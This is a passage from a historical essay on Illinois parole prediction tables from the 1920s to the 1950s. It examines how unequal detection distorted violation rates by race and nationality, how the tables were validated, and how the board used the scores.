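Ohlin reported that the overall violation rate fell from 57 per cent for 1926 to 26 per cent for 1943, and he listed changing conditions, better supervision and more careful selection as possible causes. The 1926 figure is about twice what Burgess had found at Joliet and Menard among men released by the end of 1924. It is hard to believe that parolees' conduct changed that much in two years. Ohlin may have followed his men for longer or defined violations more broadly. But the sale of paroles also became a public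 scandal in 1926, and embarrassed officials probably issued warrants more freely.

### Equal conduct, unequal records

A simple formula separates what parolees do from what officials record. Let *p* be the share of a group who commit a new crime, *d* the chance that such a crime leads to a recorded violation, and *t* the chance that a man who commits no crime gets a violation for breaking rules. The group's violation rate *V* is then

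*V* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*t*

Only *p* describes crime. The police and the parole agents largely determine *d*, and the agents largely determine *t*.

Suppose that two nationalities have 1,000 parolees each, that 30 per cent of each group reoffend, and that nobody gets a violation for rule-breaking alone. The authorities detect 60 per cent of the offences in the first group and 90 per cent in the second, perhaps because the second group lives where there are more police. Officials therefore record 180 violators in the first group, or 18 per cent, and 270 in the second, or 27 per cent. The overall rate is 22.5 per cent, so under the Burgess method every man in the first group earns a point and no man in the second does, although the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

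With a million men in each group, the recorded rates would still be 18 and 27 per cent, and the difference would only look more certain. Tibbitts would have given neither group a mark, because he ignored any subclass within five percentage points of the overall rate and each group is 4.5 points away. But if the authorities had detected only half the offences in the first group, the recorded rates would have been 15 and 27 per cent, and he would have given the first group a white mark and the second a black one.

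Differences in supervision can also produce different violation rates, even when policing is the same. Suppose that 30 per cent of the men in each group commit an offence and that the authorities detect 60 per cent of these offenders. Suppose also that parole agents send back to prison 5 per cent of the law-abiding men in one group and 15 per cent in the other. The violation rates are then 21.5 and 28.5 per cent, and the whole difference comes from men who committed no crime.

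Unequal detection can also hide a real difference in reoffending. If 20 per cent of one group reoffend and the authorities catch 90 per cent of them, while 30 per cent of another group reoffend and the authorities catch 60 per cent, both groups have a recorded rate of 18 per cent. Recorded violation rates alone therefore do not establish whether conduct differed between nationalities.

### Men who never left prison

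The tables also left out men whom a board had not released, since only parolees could succeed or fail on parole. In their introduction to Ohlin's manual, Burgess and Thorsten Sellin, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that about half of the prisoners leaving American state and federal prisons for adults went out on parole. Most of the others stayed until the end of their sentences, and the tables could not show how they would have done on parole.

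This can distort comparisons between groups if boards were stricter with some groups than with others. Suppose a prison holds 100 men from each of two groups, and 40 in each would violate parole if released. The board is generous to the first group and releases 80 men, of whom 28 violate (35 per cent). It is strict with the second group and releases only the 40 who look safest, of whom 8 violate (20 per cent). The overall rate is 30 per cent, so the Burgess method gives a point to the group the board treated more harshly.

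The result would have been different if the board had still released only 40 men from the second group but picked them without regard to risk. About 16 of them, or 40 per cent, would have violated parole. That is above the new overall rate of about 37 per cent, so they would have lost the point. Discrimination by a board could therefore improve or worsen a group's record, depending on how well the board judged the people it was reluctant to release.

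The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, a long study of American race relations, thought that Black prisoners in the South got parole much less often than white prisoners in comparable circumstances, though he admitted he had no conclusive evidence. In Alabama, as already described, white employers' demand for labour made parole more likely for Black prisoners. Burgess sampled only parolees, so his figures do not show how many Black prisoners the Illinois board had refused, or why.

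Once Illinois officials began using predictions in 1933, the tables affected which outcomes later researchers could observe. Ohlin cites a 1937 study in which Burgess concluded that the predictions had helped the board select better risks and that this was a major reason violations fell. If he was right, the earlier table partly determined who was released after 1933. Researchers could not observe whether a man whom the board refused because of his score would have violated parole.

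### The dispute over crime statistics by race

Contemporaries knew about the problem of unequal detection. In November 1928, the year of Burgess's report, Sellin published a statistical note on Black offenders. In a later article, available in Spanish as *El prejuicio racial en la administración de justicia*, he described the note as a study of racial prejudice in the administration of justice.

In a fuller statement from 1930, which Myrdal quotes, Sellin accepted that officials arrested, convicted and imprisoned Black Americans more often than white Americans. But anyone who concluded from this that Black Americans committed more crime had to assume that the same proportion of offences led to arrest, conviction and prison in both groups. Sellin called this assumption "untenable" because particular factors distorted the Black rates without affecting the white rates in the same way, and he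 added that nobody had yet found a way to measure those factors. The official figures therefore could not settle whether the two groups offended equally often, and records of parole violations have the same weakness.

Black social scientists had been making similar criticisms. According to History Matters, Charles S. Johnson, an official of the Chicago Urban League, was the principal author of *The Negro in Chicago*, the 1922 report of the city's race relations commission. SuperSummary's study guide to Muhammad's *The Condemnation of Blackness* credits both Johnson and Sellin with arguing that the way police collected and recorded crime data made the data unfit to prove that Black Americans were inherently criminal. The 1922 report discussed the subject, with sections on the courts and on probation and parole, six years before Burgess, also in Chicago, tabulated violation rates by nationality.

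According to Myrdal, the sociologist E. Franklin Frazier found that police in Harlem arrested 6,540 Black men in the first six months of 1935, and that 31.9 per cent of these arrests were for policy gambling, an illegal lottery. Lottery players seldom complain to the police, so the number of such arrests depends heavily on how hard the police look for players.

Myrdal gave further reasons to distrust comparisons by race. White people were better placed to commit fraud and business crimes, which often went unpunished. In the South, police arrested Black people on little or no suspicion to obtain witnesses, or to obtain workers during a labour shortage, and some white robbers blackened their faces to shift the blame. These examples mostly concern the South, so they are weak evidence of how much the Illinois figures were distorted. Not every bias raised the Black rate. Myrdal also noted that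 Southern courts often treated crimes against Black victims as deserving only a fine or a short jail term, which would have kept some offenders out of the prison statistics.

William Ogburn and Clark Tibbitts came to the opposite conclusion in their confidential memorandum of 1930. According to Stevenson and Cox, who found the memorandum in the archives of Ogburn's university, the two men concluded that popular stereotypes about ancestry and crime held even after careful attention to the quality of the data. Ogburn and Tibbitts found no leader of organised crime whom the records listed as a white American of native-born stock. They also reported that Black people accounted for 44 per cent of murders, a figure they called "amazingly high". They explained the figure by saying that most of these murders were crimes of passion, but gave no evidence for this.

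Sellin's objection applies to some of these findings more than others. Whom investigators list as a leader of organised crime depends on whom they are watching. The murder figures are harder to dismiss, because a murder usually leaves a body and police have strong reasons to investigate it. Black residents made up about 7 per cent of Chicago's population in 1930. If unequal detection alone accounted for the 44 per cent, the authorities would have had to be about ten times as likely to identify a Black killer as a white one. Unequal policing probably inflated the figure but is unlikely to explain all of it.

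Some critics of racial explanations also thought that differences in offending could be real. W. E. B. Du Bois, in *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), attributed crime to social conditions, but he also wrote that between 1830 and 1850 Black residents, less than a fourteenth of Philadelphia's population, had committed nearly a third of its serious crimes. He based this on admissions to the Eastern Penitentiary, and so assumed that admissions reflected offending, an assumption Sellin would later reject. He did recognise that these figures mostly described a criminal class, and thought that records from Moyamensing, the local prison, would give a better idea of the group's ordinary conduct.

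Arrest figures from 1940, which Myrdal reprints, show a similar pattern. Per 100,000 people of each race aged fifteen or over, police arrested 19.8 Black and 3.2 white people for criminal homicide, and 31.7 Black and 7.6 white people for robbery. These figures count arrests, not crimes, but policing would have to be very unequal to produce a sixfold difference for homicide if the true rates were the same.

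The memorandum does not show whether Black parolees were more likely to violate parole. A city's murder rate describes its whole population, while everyone in a parole table had already been to prison. A group could have a high murder rate and a low violation rate, particularly if most of its murderers had killed in a quarrel and were unlikely to kill again. The memorandum therefore supports the view that crime differed between groups in Chicago, but it cannot justify counting race against a parolee.

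Figures on immigrant crime were also unreliable. The Wickersham Commission's *Crime and the Foreign Born* (1931) reported that criminal statistics were inaccurate and incomplete and that crimes lacked agreed definitions. Comparisons of immigrants with natives were misleading because the two groups differed in age, and young men commit more crime than older ones. Later analysis of prison records by age found that immigrants and natives were sent to prison for serious crimes at similar rates in 1904, except that immigrants aged 18 and 19 had higher rates. By 1930, immigrants aged 20 and over were less likely than natives of the same age to be sent to prison, though not for violent crimes.

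Sellin also thought, in *El prejuicio racial en la administración de justicia*, that immigrants obeyed the law better than natives, but that their children were especially likely to turn to crime if they grew up in the crowded districts of industrial cities. Burgess's nationality factor put immigrants and the American-born sons of immigrants in the same subclass, so the resulting rate could depend as much on the mix of generations as on nationality.

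### Later measurements

For violent crime, researchers now have an independent measure that Sellin lacked. Since the 1970s a federal survey has asked a national sample of people about crimes against them, including those they did not report to the police. In a 2021 report, the Bureau of Justice Statistics compared the survey's results for 2018 with arrests. Victims of nonfatal violent crimes described about 29 per cent of the offenders as Black, while Black people made up about 33 per cent of those arrested and 13 per cent of the population. For the most serious of these crimes, the bureau found no significant difference between the survey and arrests. Arrests therefore somewhat overstated the Black share of nonfatal violent crime, but most of the gap between the Black shares of arrests and of the population also appeared in victims' accounts. Victims can misjudge an offender's race, and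 the survey excludes murder.

The distortion is much larger for offences that no victim reports to the police. Arrests for marijuana possession are the modern counterpart of Frazier's lottery arrests. The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2020 that Black Americans were more than three times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possession, although both groups used marijuana at similar rates.

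Breaches of supervision rules are the closest modern match to the Illinois "minor" violations. A 2021 study by the economist Evan Rose examined probation in North Carolina, where a 2011 reform sharply limited imprisonment for breaking the rules. Before the reform, Black people on probation were about a third more likely than white people to be imprisoned. The reform closed this gap, while the racial gap in reoffending hardly widened. Rose also estimated that about 40 per cent of the rule-breakers would have committed a crime if officials had ignored their violations. So rule-breaking was a sign of higher risk overall, as Ohlin believed, but those caught also included a disproportionate number of low-risk Black people.

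Rose's figures concern probation in North Carolina in 2011, so they cannot correct the early tables, which covered parole in Illinois in the 1920s. They do indicate that the error in those tables was likely largest for rule violations. Differences between groups in recorded violence may often have reflected differences in conduct, but the Illinois outcome also included broken rules, which by the 1940s accounted for most violations at every score.

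## What validation tested and what it could not detect

The outcome in every table was an official record, so the builders tested whether a table could forecast that record for other men. Vold wrote that only a "pragmatic test of workability" could settle the objections to Burgess's method, and that the objections would lose most of their importance if the scores picked out the right men in practice. By this standard a table was valid if men with good scores seldom violated parole and men with bad scores often did, at about the rates in the table.

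*Validation*, in the strict sense, means testing an instrument on cases that were not used to build it. When dozens of factors are searched for differences between violators and other parolees, some of the differences found will be due to chance. A table that includes those factors will look more accurate for the men in the sample than for other parolees. Burgess had not tested his table on new cases.

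### Vold's two halves

Vold divided his 1,192 Minnesota parolees at random into an "operating" group of 597 and a "control" group of 595. He scored both groups by the Burgess method on the 17 factors most closely related to the outcome, and used the violation rate of all 1,192 men, 21.8 per cent, as the average.

| Points | Operating group (men) | Violated parole (%) | Control group (men) | Violated parole (%) |
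|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 | 40 | 2.5 | 39 | 2.6 |
| 13–14 | 73 | 2.7 | 74 | 0.0 |
| 11–12 | 118 | 10.2 | 109 | 10.1 |
| 9–10 | 135 | 14.8 | 108 | 18.5 |
| 7–8 | 95 | 27.4 | 123 | 30.1 |
| 5–6 | 94 | 39.4 | 95 | 42.1 |
| 2–4 | 42 | 52.4 | 47 | 66.0 |
| All | 597 | 20.1 | 595 | 23.5 |

The rates rise together in the two groups, and Vold took this as evidence that the method was reliable and valid. He compared the operating group with all 1,192 men and found differences of at most about seven percentage points. But the operating group made up half of those men, so this comparison understated the difference between the two groups. Their worst rows differ by 13.6 points, although chance could easily produce a gap that large in groups of 42 and 47.

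A more serious flaw was that Vold chose the 17 factors using coefficients he had calculated on all 1,192 men, including the control group. He probably also based the points on everyone's outcomes and scored all the men before dividing them, because the numbers of men in the two groups add up, row by row, to the numbers in his table for the whole sample. The comparison therefore shows how much violation rates vary between random samples, but not how well the points would work on men outside the sample. Vold admitted that "operating" and "control" were not strictly accurate names, and he called for a "crucial test" on current parole cases.

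### The seventeen weakest factors

Vold also tested whether weak factors were worth keeping by scoring the 542 men from the state prison again, using only the 17 factors with the lowest coefficients. One of these was birthplace, recorded as a state or country. Its coefficient was 0.083, compared with 0.283 for previous criminal record and 0.086 for body weight, so birthplace predicted conduct on parole about as well as a man's weight did.

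Scores based on the weak factors still separated groups with low and high rates of parole violation. Of the 70 prisoners with the best scores, 2.8 per cent had violated parole, compared with 56.1 per cent of the 66 with the worst. The 17 strongest factors separated the groups more sharply. None of the 162 men with 11 or more points had violated parole, while 71.9 per cent of the 57 men with the lowest scores had.

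Vold concluded that a factor with a low coefficient could still be useful in combination with others. He then built a table from the 25 factors on which the files were most complete, and it separated the prison's parolees more sharply than any other table. None of the 141 men with 15 or more points had violated parole, while 31 of the 36 with four or fewer had. Birthplace was among the 25 factors because officials had nearly always recorded it. Within the two random halves, violation rates fell less steadily as scores rose. In one half, 41.7 per cent of the men with 9 or 10 points had violated parole, compared with 35.7 per cent of those with 7 or 8.

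Part of this success would have appeared even if the factors had been worthless. Under the Burgess method, the builder assigns points after looking at the outcomes, so every chance difference adds to the apparent accuracy. If 17 factors, each with two subclasses, were unrelated to parole outcome and to each other, chance alone would give each a correlation with the outcome of about 0.034 on average among 542 men. Adding up the points would combine these into a correlation of about 0.14. Factors with more subclasses, as many of Vold's had, would produce a higher figure. The rows of the weak table imply a correlation of roughly 0.34, so chance probably explains some of the result but not all of it.

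### Reading the same file twice

A table is of little use if two people would score the same prisoner differently. To check the reliability, or consistency, of the data, Vold reread about 200 of the files eight weeks after his first reading, and an outside investigator independently classified 63 of them.

On his second reading, Vold put only 50.5 per cent of the men in the same "social type" as before. He made the same judgment about whether a man was honest in 69.2 per cent of cases, when guessing would have produced agreement in up to half. He recorded the same parole outcome in 92.4 per cent. The outside investigator matched Vold's first reading in 41.3 per cent of cases on social type and 87.1 per cent on outcome.

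National origin was classified more consistently than any other trait, including honesty. Vold's category for how much a man had moved about also separated native-born from foreign-born men. On the second reading, all 25 foreign-born men and all 173 native-born men were again classified as such.

The close agreement on outcomes means that two readers understood the files in the same way. It is not evidence that parole agents detected every violation or treated parolees alike before writing their reports.

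### Burglars and later parolees

Michael Hakeem was a sociologist on the staff of the Illinois prisons. Hakeem (1945), in *Glueck Method of Parole Prediction Applied to 1,861 Cases of Burglars*, used every white burglar whom three Illinois prisons had paroled between 1925 and 1935. He left out Black burglars, so his results show nothing about how well the method worked for them. Of 23 factors, 21 had a statistically significant relationship with the outcome, which means that luck alone would rarely have produced a difference as large. One of these was whether the man's parents were born abroad, but its coefficient was only 0.08. Hakeem kept the six strongest factors and weighted them as the Gluecks had done:

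| Score | No violation (%) | Broke parole rules (%) | Committed a new crime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–104 | 72.6 | 18.2 | 9.2 |
| 105–134 | 51.2 | 29.6 | 19.2 |
| 135 and over | 9.1 | 12.6 | 78.3 |
| All men | 53.2 | 26.5 | 20.2 |

The impressive rates in the bottom row applied to only about 5 per cent of the men, judging from the percentages. About three-quarters were in the middle row, where the rates were almost the same as for the whole group. Hakeem built and checked the table on the same burglars, and he wrote that nobody could judge its validity until someone had tried it on new ones.

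Hakeem (1944), in *Parole Prediction Variables and the Time Factor in Violations by Burglars*, had examined whether 23 factors were related to how soon 863 parole violators from the same group committed their violations. Six were, including criminal record and contact with family, but the parents' birthplace was not. Hakeem could not control for how strict each parole officer was. He thought the differences between officers probably cancelled out, but offered no evidence for this. He listed race among the factors that the actuary at the Illinois State Penitentiary was then scoring, but could not test it because all his burglars were white.

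The tables performed worse when tested on later parolees. According to Schuessler, Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year ending June 1934, then scored 2,838 men released in the next six months. Violation rates rose regularly as scores worsened in the first group, but the pattern was erratic in the second.

Hakeem later checked the 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. The table's expected violation rates were too high throughout, by about 13 per cent on average. Ohlin found the same fault among 8,013 men paroled between 1936 and 1944. His remedy was to revise the table every year. The number of men who violated parole in their first year had a constant relation to the number who did so within five years, so he could estimate the five-year rates early. With this correction the table forecast the violation rates reasonably well.

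### How much better than no table?

A table can forecast violation rates correctly and still be of little help in predicting what individual men will do. Gottfredson and Gottfredson (1979), in *Screening for Risk*, give the example of a 20 per cent failure rate, where predicting success for every parolee is right 80 per cent of the time without using any information about them. The rarer the failures, the harder it is for an instrument to improve on that prediction.

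In 1949 Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan, another sociologist, proposed an index of predictive efficiency to measure the improvement. According to Schuessler, it is the percentage by which a table reduces the number of wrong forecasts. It compares the errors from forecasting the most common outcome at each score with the errors from forecasting the most common outcome for everyone, which is the best forecast without a table.

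In Burgess's Joliet table, 285 of the 1,000 men had violated parole, so a forecast of success for everyone would have been wrong 285 times. Most men violated parole only in the two worst rows, which contained 110 men with six points or fewer. A forecast of violation for these men would have been right for 76 and wrong for 34. The total number of errors falls from 285 to 243, a reduction of 15 per cent. The same calculation for Vold's three prison tables gives these results:

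| Table | Errors without it | Errors with it | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess, 21 factors, 1,000 men | 285 | 243 | 15 |
| Vold, 17 strongest factors, 542 men | 134 | 109 | 19 |
| Vold, 17 weakest factors, 542 men | 134 | 126 | 6 |
| Vold, 25 factors, 542 men | 134 | 98 | 27 |

All four figures are probably too high because they were calculated on the same men whose records were used to build the tables. Ohlin and Duncan applied their index to 22 published tables and found an average reduction in prediction error of 16 per cent. Too many men had scores at which the violation rate was close to the average.

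A table scores no better on the index for distinguishing a man with a 2 per cent risk from one with a 44 per cent risk, because the best forecast for both is success. That difference would matter a great deal to a parole board looking for its safest candidates.

### Shrinkage

The clearest demonstration of how accuracy falls on new cases came from the federal parole system. *Supplement To Classification for Parole Decision Policy* (Gottfredson, Cosgrove and colleagues, 1977) includes working papers on 1,223 adult men released from federal prisons. The researchers randomly selected 607 of the men for building the instruments and used the other 616 to test them. This time they chose the factors and weights without using data from the test group.

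One instrument was a regression with nine weighted factors, which the researchers chose from 67. They also tried three scales that simply added up points, as Burgess had done. These are the correlations between the scores and the men's outcomes:

| Instrument | The 607 men used to build it | The 616 new men |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, 9 factors | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Points, 28 factors | 0.308 | 0.295 |
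| Points, 9 factors | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| Points, 11 factors | 0.264 | 0.255 |

This loss of accuracy is called shrinkage. The regression had explained 12.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes among the first group, but it explained only 4.9 per cent among the second. To find out why, the researchers refitted the regression to the second group, using the same nine factors. The way a man had entered prison had raised his forecast chance of success by about 17 percentage points in the first group, but lowered it by 3 in the second. The type of sentence, which had mattered in the first group, made almost no difference in the second. The original weights had partly reflected chance differences among the first group.

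The point scales' correlations shrank much less because the scales ignored the size of each difference. This crude rule let a small gap between nationalities count as a whole point, but it also kept large accidental gaps from dominating the score. Burgess, however, did not first remove factors whose relationship with the outcome could easily be due to chance, as the researchers in the federal study did. A change of population lowered the correlation more than a new sample did. The 28-factor scale had a correlation of 0.295 among the new adults but only 0.193 among 371 men sentenced under laws for juveniles and young offenders.

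The same scale also shows how severe Ohlin and Duncan's index can be. Among the 616 new adults, none of the 57 men in the best group failed, compared with half of the 28 in the worst. But no more than half the men failed in any of the seven groups, so the scale would show no improvement on the index.

### How a factor for origin could pass every test

The two groups of 1,000 parolees in the earlier example reoffended equally often, but unequal detection gave them recorded violation rates of 18 and 27 per cent. A man's group would therefore give no information about whether he reoffended, yet it would have a correlation of about 0.11 with the recorded outcome. This is stronger than the 0.08 that Hakeem found for the parents' birthplace, and with 2,000 men it would easily pass his significance test.

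If detection stayed equally uneven, the next 2,000 parolees would also have recorded rates of about 18 and 27 per cent. A researcher validating the table on them would find the forecast correct. The factor's predictive value would not shrink, because the records did differ between the groups, and only the interpretation of that difference was wrong. Two clerks would also agree on nearly every man's group, as Vold's two readings agreed on which men were foreign-born.

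Validation on later cases can reveal a change in the records but not a distortion that stays constant. When the Illinois table forecast too many violations in 1939 and 1940, the test did not show whether parolees were behaving better or agents were issuing fewer warrants. Ohlin's yearly revisions added newer cases so that the forecasts would match the records again, but they would also have carried forward any difference between groups in how often violations were detected.

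A successful forecast also does not explain why a factor is related to the outcome. Vold's figures for body weight and birthplace are almost identical, and few people would think that a man broke parole because of his weight. Weight might have been a proxy for age or health, and birthplace for age or the part of the city a man returned to. A proxy can still forecast well on new cases as long as it stays correlated with what it stands for.

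Vold, Hakeem and Ohlin mostly checked their tables on all the men together, so they did not establish whether a given score meant the same risk for men of different races. Checking each race separately would have caught some errors, but not unequal detection of parole violations, because it would have used the same records.

A correlation could not show whether a board was justified in using a factor, because a factor that predicts the outcome well may still be one that a government should not use. The federal researchers removed race and age at first arrest from their list under the heading "ethical considerations". They removed other factors on grounds of statistical significance and reliability.

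### What one factor added

None of these studies measured a table's accuracy with and without its race or nationality factor, but they allow a rough estimate of the difference. Schuessler reports that Ohlin reduced Burgess's 21 factors to 12 without any loss of efficiency, so the nine he removed had, on average, added nothing.

Vold's results suggest a similarly small figure for birthplace. His 25-factor table contained 16 of his 17 strongest factors and nine weaker ones, including birthplace. It made 98 wrong forecasts for the 542 prison parolees, compared with 109 for the table of strong factors. If the nine weaker factors contributed equally, each reduced the number of wrong forecasts by just over one, or about 0.2 per cent of the men. This is probably an overestimate, since Vold tested the table on the men he had used to build it.

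A factor that had a correlation of 0.08 with parole outcome and did not overlap with the other factors could raise the accuracy of a scale like the federal one only from 0.308 to about 0.318. The gain would be smaller if the factor overlapped with neighbourhood or city.

Race may have added more than birthplace in Illinois, where Black parolees were a large group. If they made up 15 per cent of a sample with the violation rate Burgess found at Pontiac, and their rate was 15 percentage points above that of the other men, race would have a correlation of about 0.13 with the outcome. Adding race could then raise the correlation of 0.308 to at most 0.334. This gain would be more noticeable than the one from birthplace, but it is an upper limit for a gap of that size because race overlapped with the neighbourhood factors.

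A single point could still change a prisoner's expected violation rate by more than ten percentage points, as at Joliet, even if scoring the factor hardly improved the forecasts for the whole prison.

### Statistical rules and human judgement

The builders' best defence was that a parole board could not avoid making predictions. Gottfredson and Gottfredson write in *Accuracy of Prediction Models* that any decision that depends on uncertain future events is a predictive one. A board with no prediction table still had to guess who would violate parole, and it could count a man's race against him without writing it down. In Illinois, some officials had also been selling paroles. The foreword to Ohlin's manual, *Selection for Parole*, includes a warning that parole needs genuine standards of selection if it is to be more than "a mere legal escape route".

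A prediction table had advantages over a board member's private impressions. It treated two men with the same recorded facts alike, and anyone could inspect its rule and compare its forecasts with what happened. Vold made that comparison, though imperfectly, and nobody could have made it for the impressions.

There is also good evidence that statistical rules usually predict at least as well as people. Gottfredson and Gottfredson concluded that such rules could improve substantially on intuitive judgement. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than human experts on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies.

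Hakeem's study of burglars is a partial exception. His strongest factor, with a coefficient of 0.31, was a prognosis that psychiatrists and sociologists had made after studying each man's full history. Of the 617 men with a favourable prognosis, 73.2 per cent kept parole, almost the same share as in the best row of his six-factor table, which contained about half as many men. By Ohlin and Duncan's index, the prognosis alone cut errors in forecasting any violation by about 20 per cent, while the table cut them by about 9 per cent.

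The table did better on new crimes, cutting errors by roughly 14 per cent, while the prognosis did not reduce them. But the prognosis was one of the table's six factors, and Hakeem had tested the table on the same men he used to build it. He also worked for the same prison service as the experts, so his praise of their judgement should be treated with some caution. His figures still suggest that trained people with full case histories could compete with an early parole table. The figures are not evidence about parole boards, whose members had less time for each man and no record of forecasts to check.

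The defence therefore strongly supports using some table, but gives much weaker support for scoring race or nationality in it. A table without either factor would still have applied one open rule to everyone, and so would have protected just as well against favouritism and bribery. Vold's tables separated violators from other men without recording race at all, and an Illinois board that had dropped both factors would probably have lost very little accuracy.

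## How the scores reached the parole board

Before it began receiving scores in 1933, the Illinois board decided cases with very little information. In the mid-1920s, according to Harcourt, a supervisor of paroles and three assistants dealt with a prison population of more than 7,000. They spent two or three minutes with each man and read little beyond the prosecutor's statement and a synopsis of the case. The rest of his file was loose papers, which took the 1928 commission's researchers a day, and sometimes three, to put in order.

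A 1927 law enlarged the board to a supervisor and nine members, and groups of three began to sit at Joliet, Menard and Pontiac. The chairman told the commission that members considered a prisoner's history, education, health, habits, associates and conduct in prison, and talked to him three or four times. But the commission found that letters from judges and prosecutors had the most influence, and that many files showed a lawyer or prominent politician had worked on the prisoner's behalf.

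### The actuaries and their reports

John Landesco, who had worked on the commission's study as Burgess's co-author, later joined the parole board. At his urging, the legislature passed a 1933 law providing for sociologists and actuaries "to make analyses and predictions" for every man under consideration. Laune took the post at Joliet. By 1939 the board had three sociologist-actuaries, five investigators and about sixteen clerks, stenographers and watchmen. The actuaries scored prisoners by Burgess's method, and many were his current or former students, according to Shahan's dissertation, which Stevenson and Cox quote.

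Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, explained the system to the American Prison Association. The actuary placed each man in a risk group and gave the board that group's past violation rate. Inmate A might belong to a group in which 1.5 per cent were likely to violate parole, inmate B to one with 30 per cent and inmate C to one with 85 per cent. The board also had a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's report on the man's job and home, and, for Chicago cases, a criminal history from the Chicago Crime Commission, a private body. It then heard the prisoner. Burgess warned board members against using the rate "too mechanically", since nobody could know whether A would be one of the 1.5 per cent.

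He illustrated the method with four factors: criminal record, work record, marriage and conduct in prison. He said the statistics justified common sense in almost every case. He did not mention that a table might also score a man's nationality or race, though in the same address he praised a proposal that governors should choose board members without reference to nationality.

Lloyd Ohlin's 1951 manual shows a full report. The actuary interviewed each applicant before the hearing. The first page of the report listed the applicant's subclass on every factor, his score, and three expected rates: for any violation, for broken rules and for new crimes. Several pages of life history followed. The example in the manual concerns a man who began a life sentence for murder at Joliet in 1922. He had no earlier record, had worked on the prison's honour farm for fourteen years, and had a railway job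 waiting for him. His mother and sister still wrote about six times a month. He scored five points, which put him in a group with an expected violation rate of 3 per cent. The board paroled him in 1943, and he finished his parole without trouble.

The score in this example cannot be the one the board saw, because the man was on the docket for May 1942 and Ohlin scored him with a table built from men paroled between 1940 and the end of 1944. If the older Joliet table was still in use in 1942, his parents' birth in Ireland probably counted against him, since Burgess had found the Irish among the nationalities with the highest violation rates.

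Ohlin's table no longer scored national origin, but one prisoner's life history recorded that he was "of Irish parentage". Board members could still consider a prisoner's origin, and they also met him in person.

### Which tables scored race, and for how long

In his 1936 address Burgess described three tables then in use, but did not list their factors. Their size and range help to identify two of them:

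| Prison | Table in use in 1936 | Race or national origin | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joliet | 1,000 men, 9 groups, rates from 1.5 to 76% | Father's nationality | Method unchanged from 1934 to at least 1940; new table by 1951 |
| Pontiac | 3,000 men, 12 groups, rates from 1 to 99% | Race, and probably "Negro" neighbourhoods | Method unchanged from 1934 into the 1950s; end date unknown |
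| Menard | 2,772 men, 18 groups, rates from 1 to 99% | Not documented | Method unchanged from 1934 to at least 1940; new table by 1951 |

The Joliet figures match Burgess's 1928 table exactly, so the prison was almost certainly using his original 21 factors. The Pontiac table has the same number of cases as Tibbitts's study of Pontiac youths, in which being Black counted against a youth. Menard's table is harder to identify. Burgess's Menard sample had only 1,000 men, so somebody must have built a larger one. The table probably scored nationality too, if the actuary there kept Burgess's factors.

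The dates up to 1940 and the dates for Pontiac come from Shahan. They may understate how long race stayed in the Joliet score, since Hakeem listed race among the factors in use at the state penitentiary in 1944. He also tested a 1938 table, and a 1939 federal survey mentions a "revised" Burgess scale, so the actuaries were evidently making updates. They most likely recalculated the violation rates and kept most of the factors.

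Ohlin's replacement instrument for Joliet and Menard left out "nationality and racial origin". It probably dates from about 1950, because Ohlin described it as recently put into use and it could not be completed until men paroled in 1944 had finished parole periods of up to five years. Explicit scoring of race or national origin at Joliet may therefore have lasted about sixteen years, although the years from 1945 to 1950 are undocumented.

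The old table lasted longer at Pontiac. Ohlin wrote in 1951 that separate tables for Pontiac's younger prisoners were still in preparation. Neither his manual nor Shahan's dates show when the prison stopped using the old table. It must have stopped by 1978, when Illinois replaced parole with mandatory supervised release, according to ICJIA's *Parole and Mandatory Supervised Release in Illinois*, a history by the state's criminal justice research agency. It much more likely stopped in the 1950s.

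### Why other states did not follow

Ohlin wrote in 1951 that Illinois was the only state with a routine system of parole prediction, and Stevenson and Cox agree that it was alone until the 1960s. Harcourt counts one other state by 1961. Some accounts say that several states adopted Burgess's table, which is wrong for the period before the 1960s. The mistake is easy to make because researchers built tables from prison records in Massachusetts, Minnesota and elsewhere, but publishing a table doesn't show that any board used it.

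Harcourt attributes the delay mainly to a lack of money. Many parole systems could barely keep files. California began parole in about 1893 but had no state parole officer until 1914, and no field staff for another fifteen years or so. A prediction system needed a trained sociologist in each prison, and Ohlin thought it needed at least 1,000 past cases with known outcomes. A state that paroled few people would have needed years to collect them, and some boards' files did not contain the necessary facts.

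A poor state could not simply borrow the Illinois table either. The federal survey of 1939 considered and rejected a master table for the whole country because states differed too much in their prisoners, supervision and methods of calculating violation rates.

Boards also objected on principle. Ohlin reported that they mainly feared that members would apply a table mechanically and neglect the merits of the individual case. This fear reflected an older belief that men of common sense would reach fair decisions without tables. Ohlin replied that a life insurance company also uses tables, but still has an underwriter look at each applicant.

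Illinois started in 1933, in the middle of the Depression, so money alone does not explain why it was the exception. It had a scandal that discredited the old way of choosing, a university department that trained actuaries, and a board member who had helped write the original study. No other state is known to have had all three. None of the objections Ohlin recorded concerned race.

### How far the board followed the scores

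Neither Burgess's address nor Ohlin's manual gives the share of applicants the board released at each score, which would be the most direct evidence of how much the scores influenced the board. Ohlin wrote that the board treated the violation rate as one guiding fact among several, and that members had often told him the reports gave them confidence. Members used the scores to rank applicants and to find cases that needed a closer look.

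Burgess's figures imply that the men whom the new board released at one prison had scores predicting about 26 per cent fewer violations than the table's original mix of men. Burgess reported that these parolees had committed 40 per cent fewer violations than the table forecast, partly because the board had released more men from the low-risk groups. Correcting for this reduced the shortfall to 18.8 per cent. Actual violations were therefore 60 per cent of the first forecast and 81.2 per cent of the corrected one, so the corrected forecast must have been about 74 per cent of the first.

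The figure shows that the board's choices agreed with the table more than its predecessors' had. Members may have been following the scores. But the same result would appear if they had never read the scores and had only become stricter about criminal records, since a man with a long record also had a worse score.

The remaining 18.8 per cent is weaker evidence of success than Burgess suggested. He attributed the figure to better supervision and a more efficient justice system. But the board had been releasing men for little more than three years, and Ohlin gives three years as the average length of an Illinois parole. Many of these men must still have been on parole and could still have violated it, and Burgess did not say whether he had allowed for this.

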